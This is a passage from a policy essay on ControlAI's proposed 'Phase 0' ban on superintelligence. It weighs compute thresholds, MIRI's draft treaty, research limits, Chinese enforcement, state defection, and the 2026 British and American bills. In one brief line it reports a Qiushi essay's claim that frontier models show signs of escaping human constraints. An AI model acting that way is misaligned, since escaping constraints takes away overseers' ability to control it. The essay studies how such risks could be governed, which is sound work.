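Miotti's general reply to these problems is that the plan does not rely on compute alone. Its bans apply to models of any size, and it also includes a test that compares AIs with remote workers. If an AI outperformed them, the regulator would treat it as having crossed a compute threshold, however little compute its developer had used.

Such a test could catch a sudden improvement in algorithms that a compute threshold would miss. But the regulator can only test an AI it knows about, and a company that trained a powerful model on a few dozen chips would have no licence and little reason to volunteer. The standard is also very close to the human level at which Miotti thinks the danger begins.

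Specialists disagree about how far to rely on compute thresholds. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) put 98 statements to experts and found them divided on what role training compute should play. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends thresholds as one of the best available ways to identify models that may be risky and deserve a closer look. A threshold can do that reasonably well even if it misses some models, but Phase 0 would fail if its thresholds missed even one superintelligence in twenty years.

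Regulators could also lower the thresholds as algorithms improve. The board in ControlAI's briefs would have this power, and *Keep the Future Human* gives it to an international agency. MIRI's draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both agree.

Licensing by compute works well for a few years. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, the licence threshold would have to drop from 100 H100s to one in a little over four years. If it halves each year, the same drop would take just under seven years. After that, regulators would have to license ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

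Lowering the thresholds can therefore sustain the block for twenty years only if algorithms improve much more slowly than they do now. The ban on AIs improving AIs should help, since AI now does a large share of the work at companies such as Anthropic, but it is less clear that it would help enough. Ho and colleagues published their estimate in March 2024, before AI wrote more than a small part of the code at most laboratories. People therefore produced most of the threefold yearly gain, and Phase 0 would let them go on improving algorithms. Even a perfectly enforced ban might only bring progress back to about that rate, which is the faster of the two in the table. Having less compute for experiments would presumably slow researchers too, but nobody has shown by how much.

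### Limiting research as well

MIRI's draft treaty would restrict the research itself in order to close this gap. Its limits on compute are also stricter than ControlAI's. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size cost around a million dollars in 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would have access to all the code and data. Smaller runs would need no permission. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

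DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. ControlAI would not require a licence to train a model of that size, but MIRI's proposed treaty would ban training one. The treaty would still let people use models that predate it, because many are freely available for download and no government could recall them. It would also let them train those models further, with up to 10^23 FLOP.

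MIRI set the ban below the frontier because nobody knows how much compute would produce a superintelligence. Scaling laws do not settle the question, partly because they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. It also expected the treaty to take one or two years to come into force. If training became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP after two years would achieve what took 9 × 10^24 at the start, which is almost ControlAI's threshold. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting limits below what already exists, since it made the great powers scrap dozens of warships.

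A cluster at the sixteen-chip limit would need about a thousand years to repeat the largest training runs of late 2025. But if the compute needed to match those models fell by two-thirds each year, after six years the same cluster could do it in about sixteen months. No hardware limit that still lets people own computers can keep up with this for long, which is why Scher and colleagues consider limits on research necessary.

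A Narrow Path also warns that AI development could suddenly become more efficient. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another invention of that kind could weaken the treaty with little warning. Researchers could also find a way to build AI that differs from today's neural networks and needs far less compute, and the limits on chips would then hardly matter.

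The treaty would prohibit research that makes general AI more capable or violations harder to detect, but allow work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars. The treaty's technical body would keep a list of approved training techniques, and inspectors would check that every run above 10^22 FLOP used only those. A new technique in such a run would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could rely largely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

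They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It would make some ordinary academic work illegal, and the line between narrow and general AI would be hard to draw when the same technique can improve both. ControlAI's plan is easier to accept because it restricts what AIs may do in research and leaves human researchers alone. But if human researchers keep making algorithms three times as efficient each year, the licences will stop working long before the twenty years are over. ControlAI would then have to restrict human research as well, or find a reason to expect much slower progress.

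Research limits would not be easy to enforce either. MIRI acknowledges that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters as small as sixteen H100s. A few researchers could test new ideas on such a cluster without starting a run large enough to need approval, so the list of approved techniques would not help inspectors detect their work.

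## Whether states would adopt the block and keep to it

Limits on compute or research do little good if a laboratory can move to a country that has none. Under ControlAI's campaign plan, a few countries would pass their own laws first and then build enough agreement and pressure for a treaty.

### What the treaty would commit states to

Under the Phase 0 treaty, each state would impose the bans and the licensing system on its own territory, through its own regulator. The body that would check on those regulators would be set up in Phase 1. Miotti models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit civilian nuclear sites. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he said the new agency would track each country's compute, confirm that the country licenses its developers and enforces the bans, and help countries monitor one another.

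Phase 1 would also create GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. This international laboratory would work under tight security and could do more advanced research than private companies. It would share whatever it had proved safe with the countries that had signed.

Phase 0 alone would therefore leave each state largely to police itself, and the main reward for joining would come later. MIRI's rival treaty would have penalties from the start. Its *Summary* lists sanctions and asset restrictions and, if these fail, narrow cyber and military operations against sites developing superintelligence. A similar draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would deny AI chips to countries that stay out.

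Such clauses penalize states that refuse, but nobody could use the military clause against the United States or China without risking nuclear war. Miotti expects the same danger if cooperation fails, because one country would then have to stop the others by force.

### Three assumptions about Chinese enforcement

*Local detours on a narrow path* (2025), the fullest published critique of the treaty, examines whether the plan's assumptions hold in Chinese politics. It was written for a research sprint that ControlAI hosted with the group Apart Research.

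The plan relies on politically independent regulators, which China lacks. In 2020, for example, China's securities regulator blocked the stock-market launch of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute, after its founder Jack Ma had alarmed the central authorities by publicly criticizing financial regulation. The author would aim for competence and transparency instead of independence, following the model of China's civil nuclear industry, where two agencies inside Party-led ministries work alongside IAEA inspectors.

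The Ant case partly supports the plan. A regulator that takes orders can stop a powerful company overnight, so Chinese leaders who wanted the block could probably impose it faster than an American regulator facing years of lawsuits. But if they stopped wanting it, no regulator could resist them. The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks, because China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and decides which civilian sites to offer for inspection.

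Beijing also relies on local officials, whose careers depend on growth and investment. During the national clean-air plan of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, until the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials might protect a regional AI company in the same way. The author therefore suggests more central control, together with foreign equipment and training that would let outsiders see what local officials are doing. The author is unsure about more central control because it would give the Communist Party more power over regulation. But central inspection worked against smog, and there are far fewer very large AI data centres than factories.

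Finally, under the plan, companies would monitor themselves, as Western drug and nuclear companies do through review boards and compliance training. The critique argues that such bodies are particularly weak in China. It cites the retailer Pinduoduo, whose apps contained malware that collected users' data and interfered with rival apps. An AI laboratory with equally weak oversight could conceal how much compute it was using and still pass an audit on paper. The author proposes monitoring features in the chips, verified training records and scrutiny by the Party committees that already sit inside technology companies.

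This problem also exists outside China. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests, and the cheating went unnoticed until outside researchers found it. The author also accepts that the United States and the leading laboratories may currently be a bigger obstacle to a treaty than China.

### Why a state might leave

Even a state that enforces the treaty honestly may later decide that it no longer benefits. *Local detours* notes that North Korea stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until it could develop nuclear weapons. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when missile defence became a higher priority, and Russia left the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe when it conflicted with its regional aims.

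The author expects China's decision to depend on chips. A country that cannot make advanced chips may lose access to them if others catch it cheating. A country that makes its own has less to lose and could still gain the same lead over everyone else. In 2025 China still struggled to make the best chips in quantity, which gave it a reason to comply, but twenty years is plenty of time for that to change.

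A Narrow Path counts the United States as already self-sufficient. That is an exaggeration, because American companies rely heavily on factories in Taiwan and on Dutch chipmaking machines. Other countries therefore have some leverage over the United States too, if they are willing to use it.

The critique argues that the plan deals with defection too late by leaving it to Phase 1. The delay matters because the threat of withholding chips is strongest at the start, when Phase 0 has no international inspectors. By the time an agency could catch cheats, China might not need foreign chips, and better algorithms would let a secret project use fewer chips.

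*A Narrow Path* proposes penalties and rewards from the outset. Sanctions would punish states that stayed out or cheated. Members would get access to markets and advanced chips with built-in controls, prestigious roles in GUARD, and exclusive use of the best safety-tested models. They would also agree early to share some of the profits from any safe AI with human-level general ability.

Giftson, who reviewed the six policies for the same sprint, also found that states need stronger incentives to sign, and the sprint's reviewer agreed in a comment reproduced by Longterm Wiki. Giftson had to correct vague definitions before testing the policies, and thought that those on AI capabilities were not technically sound. Vagueness is a bigger problem in a treaty than in a national law, because rival states may not accept a common court. A government accused of building superintelligence could reply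 that its system did not meet the definition. Giftson's remedy is a moratorium on all general AI until the tools for analysing it catch up. Compliance would be somewhat easier to check, but states would give up much more by agreeing to it.

Miotti does offer rewards, though mostly through GUARD. When the podcast's interviewer asked why Nigeria should sign if it could grow faster outside the treaty, Miotti pointed to the AI that GUARD would share. The interviewer then asked whether Nigeria would receive it, since many discoveries would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Miotti replied that GUARD might release some of them only to member governments. Nigeria would still have to sign before GUARD existed, trusting the states that would run it to hand over their most valuable work.

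The argument about defection depends on a lead in AI being worth winning, but if Miotti is right, superintelligence would kill the people of the state that built it along with everyone else. In *Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, Wood (2024) considers the objection that such agreements need an impossible degree of cooperation for an implausibly long time, and answers that powerful states will cooperate once they understand that there is no point in winning a suicide race and that they can get most of the benefits from safer AI.

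A government that fully accepted the argument about extinction would have no incentive to build superintelligence, but it could still want to cheat a little by secretly building a model somewhat better than its rival's, for its army or its economy. Its rival would have the same incentive. Each might intend to stop well short of superintelligence without knowing exactly where it begins.

### The objection from authoritarian control

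The interviewer also suggested that an institution able to stop everyone on Earth from developing a technology would have a kind of authoritarian power, which some people may fear more than superintelligence. Miotti replied that rules already forbid people from building a nuclear bomb in the back garden or making biological weapons, and that hardly anyone calls this totalitarian.

Miotti also thinks early limits protect privacy, because governments can watch large data centres without looking into anyone's home. Once dangerous AI has spread to billions of people, including terrorists, keeping the world safe would require far more surveillance than exists today.

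This is a good argument for acting early, but it holds only as long as dangerous AI needs large data centres. As algorithms improve, Phase 0 may delay the surveillance Miotti fears rather than prevent it.

The nuclear comparison has the same weakness. Miotti likens compute to uranium because both are physical, expensive and fairly easy to track. But physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, whereas the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls every year.

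Nuclear treaties also demanded less of the strongest states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep the weapons they had, while Phase 0 would require the United States and China to give up something their own companies may be close to building. The 1968 treaty also came twenty-three years after the bombing of Hiroshima showed what the weapon could do, whereas states would have to ban superintelligence before any comparable demonstration.

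States sometimes accept limits in advance. In a House of Lords debate included in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a speaker cited the British committee under Mary Warnock that proposed a fourteen-day limit on growing human embryos in laboratories. The committee's work helped to set a global standard long before scientists could reach the limit. But because scientists could not yet grow embryos for that long, the rule required them to give up almost nothing at the time.

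Biological weapons are a less reassuring precedent than Miotti suggests. The 1972 convention bans them worldwide and states have rarely used them, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years after signing it. Phase 0 would also begin without international inspectors. The world survived the Soviet programme because nobody used the weapons in a war, whereas Miotti expects a superintelligence to act on its own.

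The precedents are fairly good evidence against the charge of totalitarianism, since states have banned whole classes of weapons without controlling everyone's life. They give much less reason to expect that a ban would last twenty years without a serious violation, as Phase 0 requires.

### The British campaign

ControlAI began its lobbying in Britain. In less than three months, more than twenty parliamentarians from different parties, over a third of those it had briefed, publicly backed its campaign. In January 2026 the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government about its plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence. Hansard's *Thursday 29th January 2026* records Hunt thanking ControlAI for its support.

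The Labour MP Alex Sobel later wrote of a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians, under a tenth of the two Houses. He describes them as supporting binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which is a weaker demand than a ban. Support has still grown rapidly, as the cause had almost none in Parliament two years earlier.

On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that ControlAI drafted it. The draft includes two of the main parts of Phase 0, a ban on superintelligence and a rule against AI research that people have not approved stage by stage. Its limits on hacking skills are also relevant to breakout. According to the draft's opening lines, ControlAI also wants the bill to give the state monitoring and control powers.

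Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) lists fifteen former ministers and a former head of the civil service among the signatories. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach.

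That refusal probably settles the matter for now. Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November, but Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. Ministers also had other priorities, and in July one told the Lords that the government was preparing a "regulation for growth" bill, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

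### The American bill

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

The Sanders bill resembles Phase 0 in several ways. According to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), it would permanently ban superintelligence and impose an immediate pause on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the threshold at which ControlAI would require a licence. The pause would last until a new Department of AI had its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI.

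The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). The bill is weaker than Phase 0 on self-improvement, because its summary lists a system's ability to change its own functions only as a warning sign.

The definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed before the bill reached Congress. The definition in Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which might already have covered the best models on sale. According to Stan, the bill itself covers AI that outperforms people at most tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

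Under Sanders and Casar's proposed ban, individuals who break the law could face up to twenty years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Stoll reports in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With 'Corporate Death Penalty'* that Sanders's office compares these penalties to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. *A Narrow Path* likewise proposes dissolving the worst offenders. ControlAI says it has written a draft bill for the United States, but it is unclear whether Sanders and Casar used it.

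The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both houses. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by Transformer in November, said that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

### What the three governments want

Burnham has since moved towards part of what the 70 parliamentarians wanted. On 30 November 2026 he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain will use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. Campaigners got the forum they had suggested, but the compact's announced aims do not include a ban. In December, Business Quarter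 reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law, whereas ControlAI proposes the opposite order.

Trump is unlikely to sign the Sanders–Casar bill, let alone negotiate a treaty based on it. He has softened a little since September, when he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a hoax, according to the Associated Press. In early November he told Reuters that he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

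Official Chinese language on AI risk has become stronger. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay does not bind the government. The economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards that month, ifeng reported, but its announcement did not mention a ban.

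American chip policy makes a bargain with China harder. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, from 19 November companies need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Access to such chips is one of the few things Washington could offer Beijing in return for joining a treaty. Withholding them without an agreement may slow Chinese AI for a while, but it also gives China a stronger reason to make its own. If China no longer needed foreign chips, it would have less to lose by breaking a treaty.
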